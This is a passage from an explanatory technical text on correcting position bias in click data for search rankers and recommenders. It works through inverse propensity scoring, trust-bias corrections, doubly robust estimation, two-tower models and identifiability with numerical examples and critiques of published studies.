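A platform can also look for patterns in what its recommender promotes. Varasteh and Burke (2026) did this in *Why didn't more people see it?* to help creators understand why their work reaches few people. They trained three recommenders on film and music data and defined an item's exposure as the share of users who had it in their top ten recommendations. They then trained a separate model to predict exposure from the item's popularity, its metadata and the histories of the users who received it, and this model explained 83% to 93% of the variation.

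The best predictor depended on the recommender. Popularity mattered most for BPR, a method that learns from pairs of items, and accounted for about half of the second model's feature importance on films and 70% on music. For the other two recommenders on films, the main feature was how often an item appeared in the histories of people similar to those who received it. The musical properties of songs contributed almost nothing. Varasteh and Burke class popularity as something creators can't act on, although the trade in fake engagement suggests that some will try to inflate it.

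One objection is that several of the features are circular, because Varasteh and Burke calculate them only from users who received the item and set them to zero when nobody did. They reply that they aim to describe exposure, not to find its causes. They also note that one feature built the same way contributed almost nothing, while popularity, which doesn't have this problem, was the main feature for BPR. This is a fair defence of the popularity result, but a feature that is zero whenever exposure is zero already contains information about exposure, so the figures of 83% to 93% are probably too high.

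Popular items may suit more people, so a strong link between popularity and a model's recommendations doesn't prove that the model uses popularity as a shortcut. To test whether it does, a platform could add artificial interactions to a random sample of items in a copy of the training data, retrain the model on that copy, and check whether it recommends those items more often than similar, unaltered ones.

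## How does reweighting clicks remove the effect of position?

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives more weight to clicks from positions where fewer people look. It requires an estimate of how likely people are to look at each position, called the examination propensity. Designers can estimate this by swapping items between positions or by using data from rankers that place the same item at different positions.

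Let c be 1 if a user clicks and 0 if she doesn't, p the propensity of the position, and r the item's relevance. Under the examination hypothesis, the expected value of c is p × r, so:

E[c / p] = (p × r) / p = r

The weighted clicks, averaged over many displays, equal the item's relevance wherever it appeared. In the example from the first section, each of item A's 160 clicks at rank 1 counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of item B's 100 clicks at rank 5 counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted totals per 1,000 displays are 200 for A and 500 for B. Per display, that is 0.2 and 0.5, which are the items' relevances, so B now ranks first.

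Reweighting doesn't require knowing why a user didn't click. Users who looked at A and didn't click count as zero, as do users who never looked at it. On average, the extra weight on recorded clicks makes up for the clicks lost because some users never looked.

### Training a ranker on weighted clicks

A ranker learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad its orderings are. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims and colleagues use the sum of the ranks of the relevant results, which is lower when those results are nearer the top. They estimate it from clicks as:

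estimated loss = sum over clicks of (rank in the new order) / (propensity of the position where the click happened)

For a list of just A and B, with 1,000 displays of each, the two possible orders have these losses:

| New order | Raw clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 160 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 360 | 200 × 1 + 500 × 2 = 1,200 |
| B first | 100 × 1 + 160 × 2 = 420 | 500 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 900 |

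Weighting the clicks moves B ahead of A. Each click is a separate training example, so the method works even if nobody repeats a query, as in searches of personal email.

Some mistaken clicks do no harm. Suppose people who look at an irrelevant result click on it 10% of the time, whatever its position. Weighting then rescales every item's relevance by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the best order stays the same.

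Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks, using Yahoo search data with expert relevance judgments. Simulated users looked at the result at rank k with probability 1/k, and about a third of their clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the ranker trained on reweighted clicks approached the performance of one trained on all the expert judgments, while a ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved.

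They then trained a ranker on about 7,200 weighted clicks from a live search engine for scientific articles. To compare two rankers, they mixed the results of both into one list and recorded which ranker's results got more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 searches, lost 48 and tied 83 against the site's hand-tuned ranker. It won 95, lost 60 and tied 102 against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights.

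### The price of large weights

A click at a position where only 2% of users look is counted as 50 clicks, so a few chance clicks can change the ranking. Suppose item D has a relevance of 0.4 and appears where 80% of users look, while item E has a relevance of 0.5 and appears where 2% look. If each is displayed 1,000 times, D gets about 320 clicks, and its estimated relevance is 0.40, give or take 0.02. E gets about 10 clicks, give or take 3, so its estimate is 0.50, give or take 0.16. D would rank above E more than a quarter of the time, even though E is more relevant. E would need about 73 times as many displays as D for an equally precise estimate.

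The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a chosen minimum with that minimum. This limits the weights, but it also makes E look less relevant than it is. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in E's estimated relevance:

| Minimum propensity | Weight per click | Average estimate | Error with 50 displays | Error with 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
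| 0.04 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Clipping reduces the error with 50 displays, when chance contributes more to the error than bias does, but increases it with 1,000. The clipping minimum should therefore fall as data accumulate. In some of his simulations in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, Oosterhuis (2022) sets it at 10/√N, where N is the number of displayed rankings. That gives 0.1 for 10,000 rankings and 0.01 for a million.

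Setting a minimum propensity of 1 gives every click the same weight, so it removes the correction entirely. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected ranker did better on small datasets than the weighted ranker without clipping, and clipping improved the weighted ranker there. They also found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable, but underestimating them could be harmful because it makes large weights even larger.

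### Trust bias needs subtraction

Mistaken clicks are harmless to IPS only if they are equally common at every position among people who look. Trust bias breaks this condition, because people click on poor results more readily when they are at the top. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, write the probability of a click at rank k as:

P(click) = α_k × r + β_k

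Here β_k is the click rate of a completely irrelevant item at rank k, and α_k is how much the click rate rises between an irrelevant item and a fully relevant one. Oosterhuis's simulations use values based on an earlier study of user behaviour, with α = 0.35 and β = 0.65 at rank 1, and α = 0.52 and β = 0.08 at rank 5. These values imply the following click rates:

| Relevance of both items | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 5 | Ratio |
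|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

For two equally relevant items to receive the same score, a click at rank 5 would have to count 8.1 times as much as one at rank 1 if both items are irrelevant, but only 1.7 times as much if both are fully relevant. The designer would therefore need to know the items' relevance to choose the weight, but the method is supposed to estimate that relevance. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no set of weights solves this problem unless trust multiplies clicks on relevant and irrelevant items by the same factor, which is unlikely.

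Their solution, the affine correction, subtracts the mistaken clicks before dividing:

estimated relevance = average of (c − β_k) / α_k

With these values, item A (relevance 0.2) would have a click rate of 0.72 at rank 1, and item B (relevance 0.5) would have a click rate of 0.34 at rank 5. The correction recovers both relevances, since (0.72 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.2 and (0.34 − 0.08)/0.52 = 0.5. A display without a click now lowers an item's estimated relevance. At rank 1, a click adds 1 and a missing click subtracts 1.86, because even a poor result usually gets a click there. At rank 5, a click adds 1.77 and a missing click subtracts 0.15.

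If trust is the same at every position, the correction produces the same order as IPS. In simulations on two public search datasets, the correction came close to the performance of a ranker trained on the true relevances when position bias was mild. Neither IPS nor an earlier weighting method designed for trust bias came close. With severe position bias, the correction was still improving after 8 million clicks. It beat the other methods in every setting with more than a million clicks, but was sometimes slightly worse with few clicks.

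The correction depends on good estimates of α and β. Vardasbi and colleagues got good rankings even when their estimates of α were too low, and they suggest that β may matter more. The example supports this. Estimating β at rank 1 as 0.60 instead of 0.65 would raise A's estimated relevance from 0.2 to 0.34, but multiplying every α by the same constant would not change the order.

### Items that never appeared

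Reweighting can't help an item that the old ranker never displayed, because it has no clicks to reweight. This is a common problem for recommenders, which may show five or ten items out of thousands.

The data can be recovered only if the old ranker (the logging policy) sometimes varied what it displayed. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) calculates each item's propensity over all the lists the policy might have shown, including those that left the item out. Suppose item M has a relevance of 0.4, and the policy gives it a 10% chance of appearing, always at a position where half of users look. In 1,000 requests, M appears about 100 times and gets 20 clicks. Ordinary IPS divides each click by 0.5 and averages over all 1,000 requests, which gives a relevance of only 0.04. The policy-aware propensity is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing by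 that instead gives the correct 0.4.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke prove that this estimate is right on average if every relevant item has some chance of appearing where people might look. In their experiments, a ranker trained on clicks from top-five lists did as well as one trained on clicks from complete lists. The method requires random variation in the logged rankings, which has the downside for users described earlier. It also gives a large weight to each click on a rarely displayed item, and an item that the policy never displays stays at zero because it gets no clicks.

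### Adding a prediction of relevance

Doubly robust estimation starts with a predicted relevance for each item and uses weighted clicks only to correct the prediction's errors. Researchers in other fields had used such estimators for years, but the standard version requires a record of who received the treatment. Here the treatment is looking at the item, which a click log doesn't record. Oosterhuis replaces that record with the average effect of each position. Without trust bias, his estimate of an item's relevance is:

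estimate = r̂ + average over requests of (c − p_k × r̂) / ρ

Here r̂ is the predicted relevance, p_k is the propensity of the position where the item appeared (zero if it didn't appear), and ρ is the policy-aware propensity. The bracket compares actual clicks with the clicks expected from the prediction. To account for trust bias, α_k × r̂ + β_k replaces p_k × r̂, and ρ becomes the average of α_k.

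Suppose the prediction for item M is 0.3, when its true relevance is 0.4. The policy's random choices may display M somewhat more or less often than expected:

| Times displayed in 1,000 requests | Clicks | Clicks implied by prediction | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 120 | 24 | 18 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The doubly robust estimate varies less because the implied clicks rise and fall with the number of displays. An item that never appeared keeps its predicted relevance instead of dropping to zero. But its ranking is only as good as that prediction, since there are no clicks to correct it.

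Clipping also causes a smaller error when the estimate starts from a predicted relevance. Without a prediction, a minimum propensity of 0.1 lowered item E's estimated relevance from 0.5 to 0.1. If the predicted relevance is 0.4, E would be expected to get 8 clicks, but it got 10. The two extra clicks, each weighted by 10, raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.42.

If the old ranker always used the same order and the weights are unclipped, the prediction cancels out and the method is identical to IPS. Otherwise, Oosterhuis proves that it is no more biased and no noisier than IPS, provided the position values are correct and each prediction lies between zero and twice the true relevance. The estimate is right on average if, for each item, either the prediction is correct, or the display probabilities are correct and clipping has no effect. Despite the method's name, a good prediction does not make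 up for wrong position values.

Oosterhuis compared the methods on three search datasets with simulated clicks. With top-five lists, the doubly robust method did better with a million displayed rankings than IPS did with a billion. On the Yahoo data, it achieved 1.602 expected clicks on relevant results per list with a million rankings, while IPS achieved 1.590 with a billion. A ranker trained on the true relevances achieved 1.628. When every item appeared on the page, IPS matched the doubly robust method after about 10 million rankings. With 10,000 rankings or fewer, the doubly robust method sometimes did poorly because its predictions were bad. All methods did much worse when Oosterhuis gave them the same position values for all five ranks, though the doubly robust method still did best.

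### Correcting without propensities

Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, avoid propensities altogether by borrowing a technique from econometrics. A control function is an extra input that absorbs the influence of something that would otherwise distort an estimate. Their method has two stages:

1. A model predicts the rank that the old system gave each item from the item's features. The difference between the actual rank and the predicted rank is the residual.
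2. A ranker learns to predict clicks from the features and a set of control terms, one per feature. Each term is the feature's distance from its average, multiplied by the residual.

If an item's features suggest rank 6 but the old system put it at rank 2, the residual is −4. If one of its features is 0.5 above average, the control term for that feature is −2. During training, these terms are meant to absorb the part of the clicks that comes from placement. The system sets all the terms to zero when it ranks new items.

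In theory, the residual alone isn't enough, because it comes from the same ranks and features, so it adds no independent information about position. The method therefore assumes that the old ranking was noisier for some kinds of items than for others, as it might be for new items or rare queries. Islam and colleagues tested for this uneven noise and found it in all three of their benchmark datasets. But a version that used only the residual was still competitive, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the extra terms.

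The method also assumes that the features are unrelated to any unmeasured causes of clicks. Islam and colleagues argue that this holds because the features are fixed before the old system ranks the items, and they would even allow past click rates as features. Their argument is hard to accept for click rates, because an enticing thumbnail that isn't among the features would raise both an item's past click rate and its current clicks, even if the rate was calculated before the ranking. The correction also depends on the first model's residuals. If that model reproduced the old ranking perfectly, every control term would be zero and the method would correct nothing.

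In simulations without trust bias, the method had the best nDCG over the top ten on all three datasets. These are the results with a ranker built from decision trees:

| Dataset | No correction | Best other correction | Control function | Trained on true relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| MSLR-WEB10k | 0.457 | 0.464 | 0.489 | 0.498 |
| Istella-S | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.777 |

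The comparison included a doubly robust method, but not Oosterhuis's. For these results, Islam and colleagues chose the settings of every method using expert relevance judgments, which many companies don't have. When they chose the settings using clicks instead, after removing the estimated effect of the residual for their own method, that method's scores with this type of ranker were almost the same (0.792, 0.490 and 0.762). They also acknowledge that setting the control terms to zero may remove some genuine relevance, because a flexible ranker can mix those terms with the features.

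### Judging a new ranker from old logs

Reweighting can also predict how many clicks a new ranker would get before anyone sees its lists. The designer has to choose which old clicks to use. Suppose the old ranker put an item at rank 1 in 100 of 1,000 requests and at rank 5 in the other 900, and the new ranker would always put it at rank 1. If the item's relevance is 0.5 and the propensities are 0.8 at rank 1 and 0.2 at rank 5, the item got 40 clicks at rank 1 and 90 at rank 5. Under the new ranker, it would get 400 clicks from the same 1,000 requests.

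The item-position model uses only the 40 clicks from rank 1 and multiplies them by 10. It doesn't need propensities, but it relies on few clicks. The position-based model pools all 130 clicks and converts them using the propensities, so an error in the propensities distorts the result.

Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Position-Based Model*, allow any mixture of the two. Their weight for a click on item d at old rank k is:

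weight(d, k) = Σ_j [F(j, k) × π(d, j) × p_j] / [Σ_m F(j, m) × π₀(d, m) × p_m]

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the old and new rankers put the item at a given rank, and F(j, k) sets how much clicks at old rank k contribute to the prediction for new rank j. If F is 1 everywhere, this is the position-based model. If F is 1 only where j and k are equal, it is the item-position model. In the example, setting F to 1 for rank 1 and 0.2 for rank 5 gives a compromise:

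| Method | Predicted clicks | Typical chance error | Prediction if the designer takes rank 5's propensity to be 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-position model | 400 | 62 | 400 |
| Position-based model | 400 | 33 | 297 |
| Mixture | 400 | 44 | 346 |

Knyazev and colleagues choose F automatically by minimising an approximate upper limit on the squared error. They estimate the chance error by drawing many small random samples from the log. For the bias, they calculate how much the prediction would change with each propensity and multiply that by the largest error the designer thinks the propensity might have. The designer must therefore supply these error limits as well as the propensities, but in the paper's tests only large misjudgments of the limits did much harm.

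On two search datasets with simulated clicks, the method was usually the most accurate or close to it, including when the propensities were wrong and when patterns of attention varied between items. In one test with overestimated propensities, its mean squared error was less than a sixth that of an earlier method that pools clicks from nearby ranks, even though Knyazev and colleagues had picked the best range of ranks for the earlier method in hindsight. The new method did worst when there was only one logged list per query and the old ranker seldom varied its order, because it then had too little data to choose F well.

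## Can a model separate position from relevance by itself?

Reweighting clicks requires a separate estimate of how likely people are to look at each position. Many companies skip that step by training one model to predict clicks from both the item and its position, then leaving position out when they rank new items. This works only if the effects of item and position can be separated in the log, which may not be possible when the ranker always produces the same order.

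### Three designs used in production

The simplest design is the one described earlier, which uses position as an input in training and sets it to the same constant for every candidate when ranking. In a neural network, position can interact with other inputs, so the choice of constant can change the order. Suppose a network predicts these click rates for two items:

| | At rank 1 | At rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
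| Item X | 30% | 5% |
| Item Y | 25% | 10% |

X ranks first if the constant is rank 1, but Y ranks first if it is rank 5. *Nudging Neural Click Prediction Models to Pay Attention to Position* (Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggests using either the top position or the position the system is about to fill.

PAL, a 2019 design from the Chinese technology company Huawei, avoids this choice by predicting two probabilities and multiplying them:

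P(click) = P(seen | position) × P(click | user, item, seen)

The system uses only the second probability to rank new items. This builds the examination hypothesis into the model. *Mitigate Position Bias with Coupled Ranking Bias on CTR Prediction* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that PAL also assumes position affects every user the same way, although position may matter more to someone with a small screen.

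The additive two-tower click model uses two networks, called towers. The relevance tower scores the item from its content, and the bias tower scores the circumstances of the display, such as position and type of device. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a probability:

P(click) = σ(position score + relevance score), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An early example is YouTube's 2019 system for recommending the next video, which added a small tower that received only position-related inputs. According to Hager and colleagues, Airbnb and Yandex have used two-tower models for search. The system uses the bias tower during training but ranks new items by the relevance score alone.

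The additive model and PAL make different assumptions about how position affects clicks. In the additive model, lowering the position score by 1 divides the odds of a click by about 2.7. An item with a 95% click rate would drop to 87%, losing about a twelfth of its clicks, while an item with a 5% click rate would drop to 1.9%, losing more than half. Under PAL, both would lose the same fraction. The difference nearly disappears when all click rates are low, as in many feeds, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal.

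Real users may follow neither formula. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) warn in *Revisiting two tower models for unbiased learning to rank* that additive models sometimes do worse than models with no correction, because people do not all behave the same way.

### Two items that never change places

Suppose item A always appears at rank 1 and item B always appears at rank 2, with click rates of 73% and 50%. A two-tower model can fit these rates exactly in many ways, including these three:

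| Position scores (rank 1, rank 2) | Relevance scores (A, B) | More relevant item | Predicted click rate for A at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | 1, 1 | Neither | 50% |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | A | 73% |
| 0, −3 | 1, 3 | B | 12% |

In every row, the scores add up to 1 for A and 0 for B, so the predictions for the logged displays are identical. More clicks from the same arrangement would not favour any row. If the system sometimes put A at rank 2, as in the last column, its click rate there would show which row is right.

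A model is identifiable if only one set of scores fits the data. Here, adding a number to a rank's position score and subtracting it from the relevance score of every item shown at that rank leaves every prediction unchanged. Using the same number at all ranks is harmless because it shifts every item's relevance equally, and setting the position score of rank 1 to zero prevents this shift. But using different numbers at different ranks can change the order of the items.

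### Linking positions through shared items

A model can separate position from relevance without every item appearing at every position. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves an exact condition for models that use the product formula. The condition uses a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots if the same item, for the same query, has appeared at both positions. The clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if a path connects every dot to every other. If one item has appeared at ranks 1 and 2 and another at ranks 2 and 3, all three positions are linked, even though nothing has appeared at both 1 and 3. Hager and colleagues show that the same condition works for additive models that learn a separate relevance score for each item.

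This condition explains the earlier example, in which one pair of items traded places at ranks 1 and 2 and another pair at ranks 3 and 4. Those swaps form two separate groups of positions, and one more swap between the groups would join them. In general, joining K groups takes K − 1 swaps, far fewer than random swapping in every search would require.

Some swaps need more data than others. For an item with relevance r and two positions with examination propensities p₁ and p₂, Chen and colleagues show that the number of displays needed for a given precision is proportional to:

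1/(r × p₁) + 1/(r × p₂) − 2

With propensities of 0.8 and 0.4, this comes to 5.5 for an item with a relevance of 0.5 and 35.5 for one with a relevance of 0.1, so the less relevant item would need about six and a half times as many displays. It is therefore best to move a relevant item between positions where people often look, which also harms users less than promoting a less relevant one.

When a company can't run new swaps, Chen and colleagues suggest assuming that two similar positions, such as ranks 3 and 4, get equal attention. This joins the groups without new data, but it introduces an error that depends on how different the positions really are.

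Both remedies were tested on simulated clicks in which the positions formed two groups. Without them, three standard methods predicted the clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.58 to 0.83 with true relevance. One well-chosen swap raised the correlation to between 0.98 and 1. Treating two positions as equal raised it to 0.975, which was enough to put every item in the right order.

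The condition gets harder to meet as designers account for more than position. Five positions, three content types and two device types make 30 combinations to link. In TianGong-ST, a large log of real web searches, Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 combinations of position and result type, in 2,900 unconnected groups. That count doesn't show how many searches the problem affects, since most displays could belong to one large group. In simulations with 5,000 context types, treating similar types as equal raised nDCG over the top ten only from 0.741 to 0.745 on Yahoo's data and from 0.682 to 0.684 on another search dataset.

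### Similar items in place of swaps

Most rankers calculate relevance from an item's features instead of learning a separate score for each item. Two items with nearly the same features, shown at different positions, can therefore serve the same purpose as one item shown at both. Even if a ranker always uses the same order for a given query, it may put similar documents at different ranks for different queries. Hager and colleagues prove that additive two-tower models can use this overlap in features across ranks if the relevance tower is continuous, meaning that small changes in the features cause only small changes in the score.

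The proof starts with two sets of scores that predict the same clicks. At each rank, their relevance scores must differ by a fixed amount, which the position scores cancel out. Call this amount Δ₁ at rank 1 and Δ₂ at rank 2. Now take an item x₁ shown at rank 1 and a similar item x₂ shown at rank 2. If neither relevance function changes by more than L per unit of distance between items, then:

|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ≤ 2 × L × distance(x₁, x₂)

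As the items become more similar, the two amounts must become equal. If a chain of similar items links all the ranks, the only shift left is one shared by every rank, and fixing the score of the first position removes it.

With L = 1 and a distance of 0.05, the amounts can differ by at most 0.1. This uncertainty is small compared with the shift of 1 that made A and B look equally relevant in one row of the table and different in another. But it can add up along the chain to as much as 0.9 by rank 10.

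A very flexible network weakens this guarantee because its score can change sharply between similar items. With L = 20, the limit for the same pair rises from 0.1 to 2. Extra features also weaken it because they give items more ways to differ. Two items that differ by 0.1 on every feature are 0.2 apart with four features and 1 apart with a hundred. Hager and colleagues therefore recommend fewer features and simpler networks when no randomised data are available. However, a model that is too simple or lacks important features will predict clicks badly.

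Two simulations show that a model's ability to separate position from relevance depends on the amount of data and the type of model. Hager and colleagues simulated a million search sessions using 136 features from real Bing results. Clicks followed the additive formula exactly, and the old ranker always showed a query's results in the same order. Feature-based models recovered the true position scores, whether relevance was a simple weighted sum of the features or a more complex function. A model with a separate score for each query and document failed to recover them when the order was fixed, but succeeded once some of the rankings were random.

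Karra Taniskidou and colleagues used only 10,000 examples, with 1,000 items and five positions. They fitted a model to randomly ordered data, then used it to place the fifth of the items it scored highest at rank 1, the next fifth at rank 2, and so on. Relevance was again a weighted sum of the features. A model that also used a weighted sum recovered relevance well from the new data, but a neural network still tended to rate items higher if they had appeared near the top. The network had position as an input and nothing hidden influenced clicks, so the problem was that the network was too flexible for the amount of data.

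Their remedy first trains a small model to predict clicks from position alone, so that position explains as much as it can. The main network then learns a correction to that prediction. Unlike YouTube's small-tower design, this one also gives the main network position as an input, so it can learn how position and content interact.

To test it, they took the 1,000 ads with the highest click rates in a search-advertising test set and deleted all their top-position displays from the training data. They then compared predicted and actual clicks on these ads, using a measure on which 1 is correct. An ordinary network scored 0.85, the same network with a YouTube-style tower scored 0.89, and their method scored 0.96. With two more elaborate networks, no correction did better than 0.81. Choosing ads by their test click rates probably made every score too low, because some of those ads got high rates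 by chance. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the scores.

### Why do better rankers leave worse training data?

Several researchers have found that two-tower models get worse as the ranker that produced their training data gets better. This is a serious problem for companies because they keep improving their rankers and then train new ones on the resulting logs.

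Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank*, blame confounding. Relevance is a third factor that influences both position, the supposed cause, and clicks, the effect. It influences position because the old ranker puts better items higher. The bias tower can therefore attribute clicks to position when relevance caused them.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, give a similar account of methods that learn propensities and relevance together. A good ranker fills the top positions with relevant items, which raises the click rates there, and the methods then overestimate how much attention those positions get. The solution they propose is to estimate the chance that people would look at each item at a given position, then average over all items instead of only those that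 the old ranker put there:

P(looked | position set to k) = Σ over items x of P(looked | x, k) × P(x)

One way to separate position from relevance is to first train a network to reproduce the old ranker's scores, then hold that part of the model fixed while the rest learns the effect of position. In simulations on two benchmarks, this method produced better rankers than existing methods did.

Hager and colleagues reproduced the decline but dispute that confounding explains it. A confounder distorts a comparison when the analysis leaves it out, but a two-tower model already accounts for both the item's features and its position. A lack of swaps also can't fully explain the decline, because positions are either linked or not, while performance fell gradually as the ranker improved.

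They prove that the old ranker has no effect on the scores if the model is identifiable and can represent users' true click probabilities. The ranker determines how often each item appears at each position, and so how much each combination counts in training. But a correct model has no systematic error on any combination, so changing how much each one counts makes no difference. Similarly, if points lie exactly on a straight line, counting some of them twice does not change the fitted line.

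If the model can't fit the true probabilities, the weights matter because training reduces errors most for the combinations that appear most often. Suppose two items look identical to the new model, but the old ranker knew from a business rule that one was better. Their true relevance scores are 1 and −1, and the true position score of rank 2 is −1. The new model has to give both items the same relevance score, so it attributes the whole difference in clicks between the ranks to position:

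| How often the better item ranks first | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 2 | Estimated position score of rank 2 | Estimate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 31% | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 90% | 68% | 16% | −2.45 | −0.80 |
| 100% | 73% | 12% | −3.00 | −3.00 |

With a random order, the missing information causes only a small error, giving −0.80 instead of −1. A ranker that usually puts the better item first makes the error much larger, giving −2.45. A model that applied this estimate to other items would overrate those that usually appeared at rank 2, because it would overcorrect for their position.

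#### Simulations and a live test

Hager and colleagues simulated three faulty models. One used a weighted sum of features when true relevance was more complex. Another had only 100 of the 136 features that the old ranker used. The third learned from documents that the old ranker had sorted by expert relevance labels, which the features can't fully predict. All three models misjudged the position scores, and the errors grew as the old ranker's order became less random. A ranker built to put the best documents last caused errors just as large, which suggests that the errors come from uneven placement, not the ranker's quality.

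Zhang and colleagues had also simulated good rankers by sorting on expert labels. Hager and colleagues argue that this gave the old ranker information that the new model lacked. When they replaced the labels with the predictions of a network trained on them, the effect of the old ranker shrank greatly. Their conference poster describes the earlier results as mostly an artefact of the simulation.

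However, old rankers on real platforms often use information that later models lack, such as undocumented business rules or features that engineers have since removed. The problem found in the simulation with expert labels may therefore be real but exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues also ran a four-week live test on a popular web store, where their corrected model got significantly more clicks than one that ignored confounding. Simulated clicks can't explain that gain, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because their correction might also help a model that is missing information. Hager and colleagues have the stronger theoretical argument, but their proof covers only models that describe users correctly, and no real model is likely to do that perfectly.

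#### Weighting by placement

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Hager and colleagues propose. They weight each display, clicked or not, by one over the probability that the old ranker would put that item at that rank. Inverse propensity scoring instead weights each click by one over the probability that people looked at its position. If the old ranker puts the better item first 90% of the time, each display of that item at rank 2 counts as 10 displays, and each display at rank 1 counts as about 1.1. The model then learns as if both items had appeared equally often at both ranks.

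In simulations, reweighting gave the same position scores at every level of randomness above zero. The scores were still slightly wrong, since reweighting can't supply missing features or make a simple model more flexible. Reweighting had no effect when the order was completely fixed, because each item then has a probability of 1 at its usual rank and 0 everywhere else. All the recorded displays therefore get the same weight, and no weighting can replace the missing displays of items at other ranks.

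Hager and colleagues think fixing the model is more important. They advise engineers to check whether its prediction errors correlate with where the old ranker placed items, which would be a sign of this problem. Placing some items at random would help by linking the positions and making exposure less uneven, though it would make the rankings somewhat worse for users.

### When position gets too much credit

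In the simulation by Karra Taniskidou and colleagues, the network gave position too little credit for clicks. Zhao and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found that position got too much credit on an app that recommends nearby shops. These results are compatible because, if items rarely change places, the data only partly determine how to divide credit between position and relevance, and other features of the training can push the division either way.

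Zhao and colleagues blame regularisation, a penalty on large weights that helps prevent overfitting. In their example, ten features each equal 0.1 for an item at the top and −0.1 for an item at the bottom. The true weights are 1 for each feature and −1 for the lower position, which gives a penalty of 0.0110. Changing the weights to 0.9 and −1.1 cuts the penalty to 0.0093 and adds a prediction error of only 0.0004. The wrong weights therefore give a lower total training loss, because a slightly larger weight on position allows the ten feature weights to shrink.

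In the shop data, the app ranked shops at random for a small share of traffic. Compared with that traffic, the model overestimated the ratio between the click rates of the best and worst positions by 39% with a weak penalty and by 47% with a strong one.

They call their correction gradient interpolation. It mixes the predictions of a model that uses position with those of a model that ignores it:

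prediction = (1 − ε) × position-aware prediction + ε × position-blind prediction

Suppose the position-aware model predicts average click rates of 5% at the top and 2% at the bottom, the position-blind model predicts 3.5% for both, and random traffic gives 4.5% and 2.5%. A weighted average of the two models' predictions matches the random traffic if the position-blind model's weight, ε, is one third. To avoid running two models, Zhao and colleagues train a single model and replace the position with a random one in a share ε of the training examples.

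These are the results for shop recommendations. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked display above a randomly chosen unclicked one, measured here on the random traffic:

| Model | AUC | Change in click rate in live test |
|---|---|---|
| Position-blind | 0.6970 | – |
| YouTube-style position tower | 0.6921 | −2.99% |
| PAL | 0.6965 | −2.78% |
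| Gradient interpolation | 0.7077 | +3.43% |

In the app's live test, two widely used corrections did worse than a model that ignored position, although both had beaten that model on simulated data. In a second live test, on product recommendations, gradient interpolation raised the click rate by 2.69%. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for the live results, and they did not test the other two corrections on products.

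## Do the corrections work on real clicks?

Most of the evidence for position correction comes from simulated clicks, though the live tests at Ant Group are an exception. On the largest public set of real clicks, models with the standard corrections predict clicks better than uncorrected models, but their rankings are hardly any better by expert judgment.

### Why simulated clicks flatter a correction

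Researchers usually start with a public search dataset in which experts have graded each document from 0 to 4. They convert the grades into relevance, choose a chance of looking at each rank, and draw clicks at random from the product. For example, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, use these formulas:

P(look at rank k) = 1/k

relevance = 0.1 + 0.9 × grade/4

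A top-graded document at rank 5 then gets clicks from 20% of simulated users, and a worthless one at rank 1 gets clicks from 10%. Weighting each click by the document's rank, k, recovers the right order. The researchers score the ranker against the same grades that produced the clicks. This tests whether a method works, and how much data it needs, when people behave exactly as the method assumes, but it can't test whether real people behave that way. Simulated users also never disagree with the experts, because the experts' grades determine what they click.

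Zou, Mao and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* that researchers simulate clicks using assumptions that match the methods they propose. They attribute this to a lack of data, since the usual datasets contain no real clicks and the one they found with real clicks had only 100 test queries.

Some researchers still simulate clicks because they lack suitable logs. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) needed user identities, which Baidu's logs omit, so it used simulated clicks on Baidu's documents. It justifies this by noting that the simulated click rates, which fall from 42% at rank 1 to 4% at rank 10, are very close to the real ones. But many combinations of attention and relevance produce the same click rates, so the match is weak evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

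### A billion searches from Baidu

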